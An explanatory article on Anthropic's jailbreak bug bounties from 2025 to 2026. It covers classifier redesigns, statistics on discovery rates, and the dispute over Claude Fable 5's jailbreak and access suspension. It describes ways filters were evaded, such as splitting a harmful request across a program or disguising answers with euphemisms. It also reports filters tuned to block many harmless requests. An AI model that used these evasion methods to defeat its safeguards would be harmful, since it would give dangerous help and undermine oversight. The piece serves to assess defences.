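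### The 2025 rounds

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) opened another invite-only bounty through HackerOne, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak on CBRN topics. Testers attacked Claude 3.7 Sonnet behind an updated, unreleased version of the classifiers. Anthropic wanted the classifiers ready for AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections that it expected some future models to need. Anthropic started with participants from the 2024 bounty and also took applications from other experienced jailbreakers.

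The round ran until 18 May. On 22 May, Anthropic moved the participants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found in public, such as on social media, if the jailbreaks drew out information about biological threats. A private bounty would otherwise miss attacks by people who never applied to it. In its safeguards report from the same month, Anthropic lists the bounty alongside paid monitoring of public forums and black markets.

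### What Anthropic changed

Further testing had found two ways around the original pair of filters. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless-looking material, such as a computer program, and has the model put them back together. In the other, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". The output filter scored the answer without the question, so a disguised answer could pass as harmless.

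These tricks also make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues used two such attacks on Opus 4, its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. That is somewhat reassuring, but one attack lowered the score much less than the other, so attackers may be able to find a disguise that lowers it even less.

Anthropic's first change was the exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It used about 50% more compute than the old pair. The second change was to screen in two stages. A small model checks everything and passes about a tenth of the traffic to a stronger one. Only the stronger model can block an exchange, so the small one can raise many false alarms without users noticing. Two-stage screening, newer models and other savings together cut compute to less than a fifth of what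 the exchange classifier used.

The final system replaces the small model with a probe, which multiplies each of the guarded model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results to produce a score. Activations are the numbers the guarded model already computes while producing each token. In training, Anthropic's researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger the probe. They also gave most weight to the points where the probe was most confident of harm. This let the probe treat the harmless opening of a harmful answer as harmless, which the original output filter's training had discouraged.

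When the probe's score crosses a threshold, as it did for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, a similar combination stopped more attacks than either alone, apparently because the two make different mistakes. Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add about 1% to the cost of running Opus 4, compared with the 23.7% that the February 2025 version added.

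Anthropic also says that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but this overstates the improvement. The 0.38% was the February 2025 version's increase in refusals, which was not statistically significant. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the two-filter design for the later comparison, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The exchange classifier and the two-stage system refused slightly less than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. All four systems refused so little that none could have resisted attack just by refusing a large share of all requests, as the 2024 prototype may partly have done.

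### Did the discovery rate really fall?

Each round used eight CBRN questions and the half-detail threshold. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it passed on more than five questions. The counts below are theirs, and the intervals come from treating each discovery as an independent event.

| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries (95% interval) | Attacks answering all eight at half detail |
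|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate filters | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10–32) | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1–32) | 1 |
| Two-stage system | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9–21) | Unclear |
| Final system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1–28) | 0 |

The entry for the two-stage system is unclear because the paper reports only that no attack got answers to every question in detail "similar to a model without safeguards", which may be a stricter standard than half detail.

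The 2024 bounty left open whether the filters would hold once Anthropic loosened them enough for ordinary customers. The two-filter design in the first row did not hold, which partly answers that question. Four attacks got answers to every question at half detail, the standard that nobody had met in 2024. The testers estimated that these attacks took an average of 27 hours each.

The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per query falls by a factor of almost four from the first row to the last, but the intervals overlap almost completely. At the first system's rate, testers would have found three or four high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and they found one. If the two systems were equally easy to break, a result at least that good for the defence would still occur about 15% of the time.

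The evidence on fully universal attacks is even weaker. Testers found one per 174,000 queries against the old design and one in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, which is hardly a difference. They found none against the final system, but they could have expected to find only about one at the old rate, so there would be a 37% chance of finding none even without any improvement.

Pooling the three newer designs gives stronger evidence of improvement. Together they had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the old one, and luck alone would produce a gap that large in their favour only about 4% or 5% of the time. So there is moderate evidence that the newer designs as a group beat the old one, and almost none that the final system beats the two before it. Even this is a little optimistic, because one good idea can lead to several successful attacks,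 so discoveries are not really independent.

The time taken to find attacks doesn't settle the question either. The one universal attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours, but that is only one attack. High-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system took 33 hours on average, and the only one in the final system took 30. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this was the longest "minimum discovery time" of any system, but the shortest of 13 discovery times will usually be lower than the time for a single discovery. They warn that this kind of measure depends heavily on how much testing each system received, so they prefer the rate per query.

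The number of queries is an imperfect measure of effort too. The final round involved an estimated 1,736 hours of work, or about 114 queries an hour, so scripts probably sent many of them. Automatic variations on one prompt take less effort than the same number of prompts that someone thought about individually.

### Changes to the rules

For the last two rounds, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000 and replaced four of the eight questions. It gave testers the old questions to practise on, along with the grading rubrics. It also added a 5% bonus for each additional answer with at least 75% of an unguarded model's detail. The 2024 bounty had paid nothing extra for detail beyond 50%, and the bonus partly fixed that. These changes should all have helped or motivated the attackers, which makes the low rates more impressive.

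But Anthropic also paid less for attacks that got answers to fewer questions. An attack that worked on six of the eight still counted as a high-risk vulnerability, but testers now had less reason to refine and submit one. That could have lowered the count even if the filters had not improved. The published figures are not enough to separate these effects.

Cunningham and colleagues do not think the change from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 affected the comparison much, because the classifiers provide most of the protection. That fits the 2024 results, in which the model's own training stopped few attacks. The claim is less clearly true of the final system, where the probe runs on the guarded model's activations, so changing the model also changes the filter.

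The rewards are also small compared with what a working attack might be worth to a criminal, and at least one competitor now pays more. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak on biological risks from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

### What the bounty missed

According to a footnote in the paper, expert red teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage system, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. There was no sign of this in the bounty figures, where the two-stage system had done as well per query as the exchange classifier.

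A bounty with no winner therefore shows only that the participants did not find a universal jailbreak, given the tools, time and rewards they had. It is most useful as a rough measure of the effort a jailbreak takes. Davies takes a similar view of the wider field. Red teamers broke every system he discusses, but for some models the time they needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours in six months. Computer Weekly reports much the same from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models.

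The paper reports no comparable expert attack on the final system. The system's clean record comes from about 1,700 hours of testing, compared with more than 3,000 in the 2024 bounty, and determined experts could very likely break it too.

### The bounty before Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and said in its launch post that an external bug bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". The model's filters cover cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry. When they trigger in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

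This bounty was for cyberattacks, which the earlier contests had not tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives details that make the claim look weaker. The red-teaming company Gray Swan ran the bounty with Anthropic in two parts. In the public part, people made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes took "on the order of" 1,000 hours, but they attacked Opus 4.8 behind similar filters, not Fable 5. The private part did use Fable 5, but it received only 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

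Participants also had no programming access to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a filter blocked it. Anthropic acknowledges both limits, which matter a good deal because experts had used automated tools to break the two-stage system.

Testers had found partial jailbreaks, though CyberScoop noticed that the launch announcement did not say whether they had. The public contest produced two, each of which worked on one of the simpler tasks. Outside the bounty, a firm called Trajectory Labs used a single strategy to get Opus 4.8, behind a version of Fable's filters, to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. Adapting the strategy to the launch version took five days. AISI's testers got answers to single questions about hacking within a few hours. After about two more days, they could get through some steps of longer attacks, but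 not reliably through a whole one.

All of this is consistent with the claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but it suggests that the filters resisted experts for days, which is about what Anthropic said it expected.

An internal test is better evidence of improvement than the bounty because it used the same kind of attacker against each model. Anthropic built an automated red teamer that could rewind when blocked and had up to 400 turns to complete a short hacking task. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 under its usual safeguards, and 5% with Fable 5. A human attacker might adapt better than this program, but a drop that large is hard to explain by chance or a change in the rules.

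Part of the improvement came from blocking more. Anthropic deliberately set the filters to catch many harmless requests, and they triggered in just under 5% of sessions. That is far above the CBRN system's 0.05%, although that figure counts single queries rather than sessions. Users who trigger the filters get an answer from a weaker model, which is less of a nuisance than a refusal.

### How "universal" became a political question

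Shortly after the launch, Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have jailbroken Fable 5 with several AI agents working together, and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, an Anthropic spokesperson said that this was not a jailbreak of the safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Anthropic said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information.

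If that description is accurate, Pliny got past the model's trained refusals without defeating the filters, and the result is little evidence either way about a universal jailbreak. But the spokesperson defined "jailbreak" much more narrowly than most people do, since getting past a model's trained refusals usually counts as one too. Anthropic was also the only judge of how useful the answers were.

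Days later, Anthropic was arguing with the US government over the same word. A government order of 12 June barred foreign nationals from using both models. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as one that gets past the safeguards very broadly and unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. It said that no tester had found one, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

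In the bounties, "universal" had meant passing a fixed list of questions, but here there was no list or pass mark. The distinction was still fair, though Anthropic accepts, in the draft severity scale it published after the dispute, that even a narrow technique could deserve a higher rating if it found, for example, a new critical flaw in widely used software. The draft gives the lowest rating to any technique that adds nothing to what attackers can already do, however many tasks it works on.

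By that standard, the company's better argument was that the method gave attackers nothing new. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

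Although Anthropic considered the reported technique routine defensive work, it trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming, so users lost some harmless help. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, as The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) also reported, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic said then that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for it.

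A new HackerOne program, launched with the relaunch of Fable 5, lets security researchers report possible cyber jailbreaks of the model. The announcement gave no reward amounts. Unlike the earlier contests, the program covers attacks on a product already in public use. Anthropic has proposed using the severity scale to decide how urgently to respond to jailbreak reports.

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had since cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. The Gray Swan bounty tested only hacking tasks, so its results do not apply to the biology filters before or after the change.
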